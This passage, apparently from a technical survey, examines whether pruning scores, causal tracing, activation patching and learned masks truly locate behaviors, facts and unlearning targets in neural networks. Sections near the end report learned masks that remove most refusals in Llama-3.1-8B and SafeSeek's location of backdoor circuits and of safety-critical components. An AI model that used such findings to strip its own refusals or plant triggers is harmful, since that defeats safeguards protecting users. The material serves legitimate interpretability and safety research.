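Wanda would probably struggle on LACUNA even after the subtraction, because it ranks the weights within a column only by size, and the target weights are a random selection from each column. The target weights don't seem to differ noticeably in size, since a classifier that Boglioni and colleagues trained to detect a shift in the weights did little better than guessing (F1 of 0.485, against 0.438). SNIP has a somewhat better chance because its gradients can differ between weights in a column. On a single token, though, each weight's gradient is just one number for its row times one for its column, so it also contains little information about which weights were randomly selected.

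### Finding a fact and editing it

The oracle's success suggests that knowing where information is stored helps to remove it, but earlier work on editing facts gives reason to doubt this. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fact is easier to change in the layers where it appears to be stored.

Causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, measures activations rather than weights. In one example, adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers the model's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

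They edited facts with ROME, which alters one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and tried editing each at nine layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had found the fact.

The tracing results barely helped predict how well the edits worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13).

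Part of the reason may be that ROME left little variation for tracing to explain, since its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

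Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, an edit in one layer can override information from another. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Which layers carry a fact is a different question from where an edit would best change the answer, so they argue that successful editing may not support any claim about where the fact is stored.

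This matters for importance scores because researchers often test a selection of weights by editing them. If a team adjusts the weights that score highest for refusal and the model refuses less, the team has shown that changing those weights can reduce refusal. To use this as evidence of where refusal is located, the team would also have to show that the same adjustment works less well on other weights. The attempt to train super weights showed that, at least for fine-tuning, random weights can work better than chosen ones.

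### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues had to trust causal tracing to locate the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty by putting the facts in a known place. They also compared the right weights with an equal number of wrong ones, a comparison missing from LACUNA.

They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and two models, one with seven billion weights and one with eight billion. They first trained a model on 90% of the questions, changing all its weights. They then chose a random 10% of the units in the feed-forward blocks and taught the model the remaining questions by changing only those units' output weights. They tried two ways of making the model forget those remaining questions. One changed the same units again, and the other changed a different random 10%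 while keeping the original units frozen.

Damaging any model badly enough will make it forget, so the conditions were compared at many strengths of unlearning. One measure was the area under a curve that plots how much the model still knows of the other questions against how much it has forgotten of the target questions. The other was how well it had forgotten the target questions when its general usefulness had dropped to 95% of the original level.

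Knowing the location made no detectable difference. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures, the right units did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the wrong units in seven, and no p-value was below 0.3. High p-values alone do not establish that two conditions are equal, but the average areas under the curve never differed by more than 0.007, while the areas for different unlearning methods ranged from about 0.44 to 0.64.

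One objection is that these methods train only on the model's final output, which gives little guidance about how each layer should change. So the researchers pushed the output of every feed-forward block toward its value in the model that had never learned the target questions. Changing the wrong units reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

The researchers also tried three published localization methods on facts that the models had learned with all their weights. They compared unlearning in the 10% of units each method picked with unlearning in a random 10%. Random selection did better on both measures in both models.

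| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B: area under the curve | OLMo-2-7B: area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

WAGLE is the most relevant of these to pruning scores. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss on the information to forget, as SNIP does, and adjusts the result to protect other knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues averaged its scores over each unit's output weights, which its inventors had not intended. In a follow-up on Llama, they therefore applied it to single weights and changed the top 80%, as in its original setting. It again did slightly worse than random (0.532 against 0.536), but this is a weak test because any two selections of 80% must share at least three-quarters of their weights. In two other follow-ups with whole units, WAGLE did slightly better on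 the area measure but worse on the other measure.

### Stored information and suppressed information

These results seem to contradict LACUNA, where the oracle did best. However, Boglioni and colleagues compared their oracle with methods that differ from it in several ways, including the training objective and the number of weights they can change. They did not run the oracle's algorithm on an equally large random set of the wrong weights, so its advantage might come from those differences and not from knowing the location.

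The two studies also measure different things. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested the model's outputs after unlearning. When they changed the wrong units, the units that had learned the facts stayed the same, so the facts were presumably still there and the changed units had learned to cancel them. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the information could come back. They fine-tuned each model on the details of other invented people, then prompted it up to 200 times for the details it should have forgotten. Many of the email addresses returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Fewer returned after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle.

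Changing almost any part of a model may therefore be enough to stop it from stating a fact, but removing the fact for good may require changing the weights that hold it. The evidence for the second claim is still thin. SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle for phone and license numbers, even though its changes were spread almost evenly over target and other weights. An experiment combining the two designs could settle the question by using the same algorithm to unlearn facts in the right units and in the wrong ones, then trying to bring the facts back.

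### Saliency masks in image classifiers

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-pass score for single weights in a similar way. It studied SalUn, a method that makes an image classifier forget one class, such as cats. SalUn ranks the weights by gradient size on images of that class and trains only the top-ranked weights, using random wrong labels for those images.

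Habbati and colleagues varied only which weights the training could change. They compared SalUn's selection with an equally large random selection and with no restriction, for ten classes and three random seeds on each of two image datasets. In every condition, the network stopped predicting the class it was trained to forget. To test whether it still represented the class internally, they averaged its final activations for five images of the class and used the average to recognize other images of it. The table gives the share recognized for CIFAR-10.

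| Weights trained | Images of the forgotten class recognized |
|---|---|
| SalUn's selection | 93.2% |
| Random selection of the same size | 93.9% |
| All weights | 93.6% |
| Network retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% |

This study tested for equivalence, unlike most studies that find no difference. The three unlearning conditions were within five percentage points of each other, a margin the researchers had set in advance. On CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, this measure was too noisy to show whether the conditions were equivalent, but they were equivalent when measured with a classifier trained on the network's activations.

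Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to where the gradients are concentrated. On CIFAR-10, before any weights were selected, the last layers had about 92% of the squared gradient for the forgotten class. They had about 95% for the other classes, so the concentration has little to do with which class the network is supposed to forget. The selections were also not very specific to a class. Selections for two different classes had an average IoU of 0.397, and the selection for a class had an average IoU of 0.395 with the selection for the rest of the data. Chance would give 0.333, because each selection contained half the weights.

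Concentration in the last layers can explain why all three conditions changed the same part of the network, but it does not by itself explain why the choice of weights within those layers made no difference. Any half of a layer's weights may simply be enough to make the change. The researchers also tried selecting 10% to 70% of the weights for three classes and found no consistent advantage for SalUn, but localization studies often select 1% or less.

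Another experiment froze the last layers and trained only the earlier ones. The network could still be trained to stop naming the class, and a simple classifier could still identify the class from its activations. This agrees with the results for language models, where forgetting at the output also did not require changes in one particular place. The study concerns gradient size, though, and does not test SNIP or Wanda.

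### Locations that change during training

Even a correct location can become outdated once training resumes. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and repeatedly measured which connections between weight matrices mattered for a task. These connections shifted considerably, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. Attention matrices shifted much more than feed-forward ones.

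A researcher who finds the important parts first and then trains only those may therefore freeze parts that would have become important during training. Chen and colleagues associate factual knowledge with the more stable feed-forward blocks, and they argue that this approach has looked successful mainly because people have used it for that kind of knowledge. Their results concern whole matrices, but they are consistent with the finding that freezing did not protect refusals during fine-tuning.

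### How artificial the known locations are

A user of importance scores could object that these tests are unfair because no ordinary model stores information in a random scatter of weights. Ordinary training can change every weight, and the largest changes tend to occur where the gradients are largest. A score that uses activations or gradients might find those weights and still fail to find weights chosen by a random number generator. The LACUNA models could not memorize the profiles in 1% or 2% of the weights, which also suggests that it is hard to store information in a random scatter. Failure on LACUNA could therefore understate how well a method works on behavior that a model has learned naturally.

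Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in one place, and suggest confining sensitive information to chosen weights during training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues likewise say their results may not apply to models trained in the usual way.

The results of Chang and colleagues are some evidence against the objection that the artificial test rewards the wrong methods. The methods they tested ranked in much the same order whether the text was stored in randomly chosen units or memorized in ordinary training. But they tested whole units, where activations are informative, and scattered single weights are harder to find.

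Some naturally learned information also appears to have a location worth finding. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies lists of weights that encode hundreds of particular concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these weights and mostly suppressed the concepts as the model ran. Deleting the weights directly removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. This supports the idea that an unlearning method can score well without changing the weights that store the knowledge, and that the location of those weights can still matter.

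The same training procedure could produce a fairer version of LACUNA. In preliminary runs, Boglioni and colleagues also assigned each group a random set of whole attention heads and feed-forward units, and the models memorized the profiles about as well as with scattered weights. They chose scattered weights because that requires no assumptions about the model's architecture. With whole units, the assigned weights would lie along rows and columns of the matrices, a pattern that SNIP and Wanda are better able to detect. If a score failed on this version too, even after subtracting what the model needs for the other profiles, the artificial scatter could not explain the failure.

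## Intervening on activations instead of scoring weights

Researchers usually compute pruning scores for a behavior on one kind of text, such as a set of refusals. Activation patching instead uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher copies one activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other and measures how much the output changes.

### Patching one pair of prompts

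*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, sorts goals into short-term and long-term. One prompt begins "The goal is to cook a warm dinner for the family", and the paired prompt begins "The goal is to become a top chef in the city". Each opening is followed by a question about whether the goal is short-term or long-term. The correct answer is "short" for the first prompt and "long" for the second.

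The procedure has five steps. The numbers are invented.

1. Run the dinner prompt (the clean input). Record every activation and how strongly the model prefers "short", measured as its score for "short" minus its score for "long" before it turns scores into probabilities. Suppose this is +4.
2. Run the chef prompt (the contrasting input) and record the same things. Suppose the preference is −4.
3. Run the chef prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of the attention block in layer 24 at the last token, with its value from the dinner prompt. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
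4. Record the new preference. Suppose it is −1.5.
5. Divide the change by the whole gap between the two prompts:

effect = (patched − contrasting) / (clean − contrasting) = (−1.5 + 4) / (4 + 4) ≈ 0.31

An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Over 160 real pairs, the attention blocks in layers 24, 26 and 30 each recovered about a third of the gap on their own.

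The last step only works if the gap is reasonably large, because dividing by a tiny gap makes the result unstable. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used the same formula to locate facts. For this reason, they left out facts to which the model gave a probability below 0.1 in one comparison.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting an activation from the contrasting prompt into the clean run. The first direction tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, and the second tests whether the answer depends on it. The two results can differ a lot. On 71 prompt pairs about choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, swapping out the layer 24 attention output removed about 56% of the preference, but restoring it recovered only about 17%.

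This gap fits better with several components that all have to work together than with redundancy, which is how Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret it. If the model had a backup for this component, swapping the component out should do little and restoring it should do a lot.

### What the contrast cancels

To answer either prompt, the model has to read English, understand the question and produce one of two words. Activations that support these abilities equally in both runs have nearly the same values, so swapping them changes almost nothing. A loss computed on single responses doesn't filter out these shared abilities.

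A super weight would pass a necessity test for almost any behavior. But the enormous activation it creates is the same from one prompt to another, so copying that activation between prompts would have no effect.

Set difference serves the same purpose less precisely, because the two datasets it compares can differ in length, topic and style as well as in the behavior. Matched pairs keep most of these the same.

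The contrast can also hide parts of the model that the behavior depends on. If an attention head detects that the question is about time, it does the same on both prompts, so patching it has no effect, even though the model could not answer without it. A patching result therefore shows only what makes the model output "short" *rather than* "long", and a different contrast can give a different result.

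Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) demonstrate this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* with two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Both models reacted strongly to reversing direction words such as "left" or deleting the instruction. They reacted much less to more abstract wording or to the name of an object that was not in the scene. Someone who tested only more abstract wording might conclude that the instructions hardly matter.

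### Zero, the average or another prompt's value

Researchers who remove a component have to replace its activation with some other value. Suppose one component has an activation of 11 on the dinner prompt, 9 on the chef prompt and 10 on average over ordinary text. A second component's activation is always 10. Each unit of either activation adds 0.5 to the preference for "short". The table shows how far that preference falls on the dinner prompt.

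| Replacement value | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value on the chef prompt | 1.0 | 0 |

Zeroing makes the components look about equally important because most of the effect comes from a constant unrelated to dinners or chefs. The other two replacements correctly identify the first component but give different effect sizes, because replacing an activation with its average measures how far this prompt departs from typical text, while replacing it with its value on the chef prompt measures the difference between the two prompts.

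An average can also be a value that the model never produces. Suppose an activation is +1 on half of all texts and −1 on the rest, and a later layer squares it. The later layer always computes 1, but if the activation is replaced with its average, the layer computes 0. Resampling avoids this problem by using the component's value on another prompt. That prompt can be chosen to differ from the original in one respect, or it can be a random text. With random texts, researchers must average over many draws, and the result no longer isolates the effect of one difference.

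Park and Jo provide some evidence on how much the choice matters in masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They first ran causal tracing, adding noise to the subject's name and then restoring the clean feed-forward outputs in ten neighboring layers at a time. Separately, they left the prompt intact and zeroed the feed-forward outputs in the same groups of layers.

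Zeroing and restoring ranked the groups of layers in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 for the model LLaDA and 0.98 for the model Dream. But neighboring groups share nine of their ten layers, so both sets of results change gradually from one group to the next, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The agreement supports a claim about a broad region of the network, but it does not show that the two methods would agree about single attention heads.

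### Attribution patching and its relation to SNIP

Measuring every effect directly takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all of them from one run on each prompt and one backward pass. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive it from a Taylor expansion. Let M be the output score, *a* a component's activation in the run to be patched, and *a′* its value in the other run. Then

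M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · (gradient of M at a)

SNIP's estimate for deleting a weight has the same form:

L(0) − L(w) ≈ (0 − w) · (gradient of L at w)

Attribution patching and SNIP both multiply a change by a slope. Attribution patching uses the change in an activation between two prompts, and SNIP uses the change in a weight when it is set to zero.

The relation is even closer on a single token. A weight W_ij multiplies its input x_j and adds W_ij·x_j to output *i*, so deleting the weight removes that contribution. SNIP therefore gives the attribution patching estimate for setting the contribution to zero. For a contrasting prompt with input x′_j, the corresponding estimate would multiply W_ij·(x′_j − x_j) by the slope of the score with respect to output *i*.

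In the earlier two-weight example, the weights were 3 and 0.2 and their inputs were 0.1 and 10. Suppose a contrasting prompt raises the first input to 0.6 and leaves the second at 10. On the original prompt, deleting the weights removes contributions of 0.3 and 2.0, so the second looks more important. Between the two prompts, however, the contributions change by 1.5 and 0, so the whole difference in the output comes through the first weight.

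As evidence about behavior, SNIP is therefore limited less by its use of a gradient than by what it multiplies the gradient by and whether anyone checks the estimate with a real intervention. The output score matters too. SNIP uses the loss, which flattens out when the model is nearly certain of the calibration text, so SNIP scores shrink. Using the difference between two answers' scores, before the model turns them into probabilities, avoids this cause of shrinkage.

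### Comparing the estimates with real interventions

Zhang and Wang measured real patching effects for 14 combinations of model and task. They calculated the average error of the estimates for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Errors were 15–22% when the model had to identify which of two named people received something, 7–44% when it had to complete a span of years with a later year, and 42–69% when it had to recall a fact.

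They also tested a correction that adds the curvature term of the Taylor expansion. Another version, which needs more compute, splits the change in activation into five smaller steps and applies the correction at each.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
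| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction usually helped, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. For facts, five steps barely reduced the error, which is puzzling because the estimate has to converge on the real effect with enough small steps. Either the output changes very irregularly along the way, or the estimate and the measurement are of slightly different interventions. If the second explanation is right, the error figures for facts make attribution patching look less accurate than it is.

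Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change, which is hard to predict from the patched component alone. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by real effect on the names task but 27th by estimated effect, which was less than a quarter of the true size. The estimated and real rankings of attention heads had Kendall correlations between 0.35 and 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. A short list based on the estimates will contain many of the right heads but miss some important ones.

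Averaging over more prompts does not necessarily fix this. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that attribution patching tends to misjudge a component in the same direction on different prompts. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. These patterns make the errors easier to correct. The researchers measured real effects on a few prompts, calculated each component's typical error and used it to adjust the estimates for other prompts. On factual recall, this cut the error in the average effects by 75–79%.

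Park and Jo compared a gradient estimate with actual restoration in masked diffusion models and found closer agreement, with rank correlations of 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. Their estimate multiplied each activation by its gradient, so it used zero as the replacement, as SNIP does. But they again compared overlapping groups of ten layers, so the result provides little evidence about estimates for individual components.

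Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied both methods to the prompts about rewards. Both identified attention in layers 21 to 24 and the feed-forward block in layer 31, though the researchers did not report a correlation. Their results seem to conflict for attention in layer 25. The estimated effect of restoring its clean activation was strongly negative, as if that activation pushed the model toward the wrong answer. In real patching, restoring it recovered more than swapping it out disrupted, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate.

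They also report that four methods, including a classifier trained to read the preference from the activations, all placed it in layers 17 to 35. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so this range covers more than half of them. The agreement on attention in layer 24 is more convincing because it is more specific.

Attribution patching can also be more reliable in one model than in another that does the same job, so a check on one may not carry over to the other. Wulff and Cangelosi found that it closely tracked real patching in one of their robot models, GR00T N1.7, but not in the other, π0.5.

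A practical compromise is to estimate every effect, then measure those with the largest estimates and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, an important component with a low estimate, like the GPT-2 head, would never be measured. The same approach would work for SNIP. A researcher could delete a few hundred weights one at a time and compare the measured changes in loss with the scores.

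### Prompt pairs, positions and components

Patching takes a lot of compute even in a small model. Testing one attention output at a time in Qwen3-4B, across 36 layers and 34 token positions, takes 1,224 runs for a single pair of prompts. Testing one weight at a time would take billions of runs. Researchers therefore usually patch attention heads, feed-forward blocks or whole layers. This can show that layer 24's attention matters, for example, but not which of its millions of weights matter.

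The pairs also take work to build, and their wording can affect the result. In the experiment on goals, 46% of the pairs contrasted an everyday activity with a career or mastery of a skill, and words such as "top" and "professional" appeared more often in the long-term prompts. The components might therefore respond partly to words associated with ambition. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that layer 24's attention also ranked first on the prompts about rewards, which do not use such words.

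This makes vocabulary a less likely explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that the layer could still be where the model's choice between any two options is determined. They also found that a classifier could predict an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, from layers 19 to 31 with about 95% accuracy. A useful control would be to patch pairs of prompts with a different two-way question, such as whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable. If layer 24 dominated there too, its role would not be specific to time.

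They also excluded 40 of their original 200 pairs because the model answered them incorrectly. This is common, since patching needs two different answers to compare, but it means the results describe only cases in which the model succeeds.

Token position also complicates patching. Swapping activations position by position requires prompts whose tokens line up. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched only the last token, attention in layer 18 did not stand out, but it became a major contributor when they patched all positions together. Refusals are harder to study this way because harmful and harmless requests often differ in length and subject, and the model responds with whole sentences. Even if two requests differ by only one word, such as "bomb" and "cake", the swapped activations carry everything the model associates with those words, including much that is unrelated to harm.

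Patching shows where information that affects the answer passes through the model on these prompts, but not which weights store it. Park and Jo also compared the results of restoring activations with the layers where factual edits worked best. The correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Gradient estimates, zeroing and restoration all gave similar results for Dream, so using a different localization method would not have predicted where to edit.

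### Circuits that move during training

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behavior. Chen and colleagues, who found that circuits shift during fine-tuning, also tested how useful the original circuit is for choosing which components to train. In Mistral-7B, they identified 800 components important for arithmetic, such as the matrices of individual attention heads, and trained only those. For comparison, they trained 800 randomly chosen components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward parts.

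Training only the identified components or only random ones worked better than training the whole model, but the identified components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Training fewer components evidently helped, whichever they were. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the finished version, and used it to choose which components of the original model to train. This worked considerably better, which suggests that knowing where to train is useful, but that the circuit found before fine-tuning was out of date. The method isn't practical, because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first.

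Chen and colleagues offer only modest evidence for their suggestion that localization is more useful for factual knowledge than for skills. When they made the model forget hazardous biology, training the identified components gave a forgetting score of 0.736, compared with 0.716 for random components. For continuing a repeated pattern, a skill that depends on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. The gap is larger for knowledge, but it is only 0.02 and comes from one dataset.

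### Using measured head effects to prune weights

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined the magnitude of each weight with the measured effect of disabling its attention head. They set the output of each head to zero, one head at a time, and measured how much the loss rose on math, science and general reasoning problems. They converted these increases to a scale from 1 to 10, multiplied the magnitude of each weight by its head's value, and removed the weights with the lowest products.

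The first step does intervene, but it uses zero as the replacement and has no contrasting prompt, so a head that supports all language can get a 10 for reasoning. Within a head, the method distinguishes weights only by magnitude. It doesn't measure the effects of feed-forward blocks, so it gives their weights the average number for the attention heads in the same layer.

The table compares this method with Wanda on Llama-3-8B.

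| Weights removed | Math: Wanda | Math: head scores | Science: Wanda | Science: head scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.5% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 74.2% |
| 20% | 72.1% | 65.4% | 43.9% | 70.8% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 8.5% | 30.1% |

The head scores did much better than Wanda in some cases, but the results were erratic. With Wanda, math accuracy was higher after removing 20% of the weights than after removing 10%. In Mistral-7B, both methods did better on the science questions after removing 50% than after removing 20%. Sheth and colleagues graded only a final line in a fixed format, so some of these changes may reflect whether the model followed the format. When half of Llama's weights were removed, perplexity was 428 with the head scores and 56 with Wanda. The researchers attribute the higher perplexity to the crude treatment of the feed-forward blocks.

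The only comparisons were with Wanda and the unpruned model, so the results do not show how much the measured effects contributed. Further comparisons could prune by magnitude alone, or shuffle the measured effects among the heads in each layer and prune again, leaving the feed-forward scores unchanged. If the shuffled version preserved reasoning equally well, knowing which heads mattered would have added nothing.

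## Learned masks and parameter decomposition

Patching every weight separately would take billions of runs. Learned masks avoid this by switching many weights on and off together and using gradient descent to find a small set that is enough to produce the behavior. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used such masks to study what BERT, an early language model, had learned about grammar.

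### Learning which weights to keep

Cao and colleagues multiplied each weight by a mask value between 0, which deletes the weight, and 1, which keeps it. Each mask had an adjustable parameter that determined how likely its value was to be above zero.

1. Draw a random value for every mask, using the current parameters.
2. Run the masked model on some examples and measure its loss on the task.
3. Add λ times the expected share of weights kept, where λ sets how strongly to favor small sets.
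4. Adjust the mask parameters to reduce this total, without changing the weights themselves.

SNIP computes the gradient for such masks once, with every weight active. Mask training recomputes it thousands of times with many other weights switched off, so it can detect interactions between weights that SNIP misses.

The earlier unit outputs min(1, w₁ + w₂), with both weights equal to 1, and SNIP gives both a score of zero. Suppose the penalty is 1 for losing the output and 0.1 for each weight kept. The total is then 0.2 with both weights, 0.1 with one, and 1 with neither. Whenever a random draw switches off w₁, the loss becomes sensitive to w₂, so training leads the mask to keep one of them.

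But chance determines which one the mask keeps, and the intact network could produce the behavior without it. A mask trained to preserve a behavior is therefore evidence that what it keeps is sufficient for that behavior, not that it is necessary.

Mask training also takes much more computation than computing a one-pass score. In Arora and Teuscher's pruning experiments, finding a mask for ResNet-20 took about as much computation as training the network. A faster version took about an eighth as much and lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

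### Masks that create the behavior

A mask can also produce a behavior that the intact model does not have. Suppose a unit receives the same input through two weights, +1 and −1. Its output is always zero, but masking the second weight makes it copy its input. Someone who saw only the masked network might conclude that the original network contained a copying mechanism.

This can happen in large networks too. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masking alone adapted an image classifier to new tasks. Arora and Teuscher describe "supermasks", which extract working classifiers from networks whose weights are still random. In BERT, a mask for every weight in the layers Cao and colleagues studied would involve about 42 million choices, so many that learning the mask could build something new.

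To measure how much the masks could create on their own, they repeated the procedure on models with random weights. In these tests, each mask covered a whole unit, which reduced the number of choices to about 55,000. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
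| Finding grammatical relations between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names of people, places and organizations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

On parts of speech, masks scored only about six points higher with trained layers than with random ones. The word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, already contain much of the answer, since many words are usually used as only one part of speech. On grammatical relations, the difference was about 33 points. Cao and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the masked model's output, so some of the success with random layers may come from the classifier.

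In trained BERT, the surviving weights were concentrated in different layers for different tasks, with those for parts of speech in the lowest layers, followed by grammatical relations and then names. In the models with random layers, they were spread evenly. The concentration therefore reflects something BERT had learned and is not just an artifact of the method.

Better controls for refusal would be a mask of the same size trained on a model that has never learned to refuse, or one trained for an arbitrary rule, such as refusing requests with an even number of words. If those masks worked as well as the refusal mask, the refusal mask's success would be little evidence of how the original model refuses. A random language model would be too easy a control, because it cannot write a sentence.

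Changing the training objective can also help. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) removed the extra classifier from Cao and colleagues' method and allowed the mask to be trained to match the full model's outputs instead of the correct answers. With this objective, training does not favor masks that outperform the model they are supposed to explain. The adapted method can also replace activations with their values on another prompt, as in activation patching.

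### Masks for refusals and backdoors

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns one score per component, whereas older methods need a separate mask for every set size. At each step, it picks a random number of components to keep and shifts all the scores by the same amount until the masks add up to that number. Because the same scores have to work for every set size, they give a single ranking of the components.

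They also prove that the first training step uses the same formula as attribution patching, so the difference between the two methods comes from the training that follows.

Arora and colleagues' method leads a benchmark for finding the components behind a task, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a higher score does not necessarily mean a closer match to the full model. If the selected components reproduced the full model's preference for the right answer, however many were selected, they would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means they often favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues recognize this problem and add a measure of whether the components still favor the right answer. On that measure, integrated gradients came close to their method and sometimes beat it.

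They then applied the method to the weights of a chat model. A mask determined which parts of the chat model to return to their values in the base model from which it was trained. They trained the mask by reinforcement learning, rewarding helpful answers to harmful requests. The mask operated on whole rows of weights and some scaling vectors, not on single weights.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The gradient ranking used the same objective as the mask.

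| Version | Weights changed | Harmful answers | Math | Following instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | none | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| Learned mask | 1% | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| Gradient ranking | 1% | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Removing one refusal direction | 27.6% | 68.6 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 68.6 |

This is good evidence that optimization can find a more selective set of weights than gradients alone. The mask preserved most other abilities even though Arora and colleagues did not subtract weights important for general text. The reward probably helped preserve them, because an incoherent answer is not helpful.

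The experiment showed that restoring these rows ends most refusals in this model, but it didn't rule out other sets of rows with the same effect. The masked model also gave more harmful help than the base model, which scored 52.7 when prompted to act as an assistant. The gap may exist because the base model follows instructions badly, but the search may also have found a combination of old and new weights that gives more harmful help than either set alone.

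In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained masks to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model produce an attacker's chosen output. They used one mask for the backdoor and another for the rest of the model. Removing the backdoor circuit, 0.42% of the model, reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general performance.

They also found a set of 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of units whose removal raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general capabilities. When they froze this set during later fine-tuning for helpfulness, the model retained 96.5% of its safety. Wei and colleagues had much less success with freezing, but they froze scattered weights in different models, so the difference in results does not show that learned masks are better at finding what to protect.

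The backdoor result tests necessity more directly than a mask that only preserves a behavior. But the training objective rewarded the rest of the model for ignoring the trigger, so the search was partly designed to produce this result. A useful control would run the same search on a trigger the model had never learned and examine the "circuit" it returned.

### Different masks that work equally well

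Researchers usually judge a mask by its faithfulness, or how closely the selected part reproduces the full model's behavior. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the case where two circuits with little overlap are both faithful on the same task. The unit with two interchangeable weights is a small example. Retraining the mask on the same data from a different random start would reveal some of these alternatives.

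Choosing a mask by faithfulness can also select the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several discovery methods 30 times per task, on tasks with a known reference circuit. When the same method found two circuits of the same size, the more faithful one sometimes matched the reference less well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that averages also hide failures on individual inputs, and cites evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

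These problems remain when a method learns masks over individual weights. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes a method that jointly learns masks for weights and for the connections between components. This shows the selected circuit in more detail, but also gives the search more ways to fit the task.

### Splitting a matrix into directions

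All the masks over weights described so far select entries or groups of entries of the original matrices. A mechanism may not line up with those entries. Consider this matrix, which is the sum of two simpler ones:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Part A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Part B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Part A responds to the sum of the two inputs, and part B to their difference. Inputs (1, 1) give the output (4, 4), which comes entirely from A, while inputs (1, −1) give (2, −2), which comes entirely from B. The two parts have different functions, but every weight in the original matrix includes a contribution from both.

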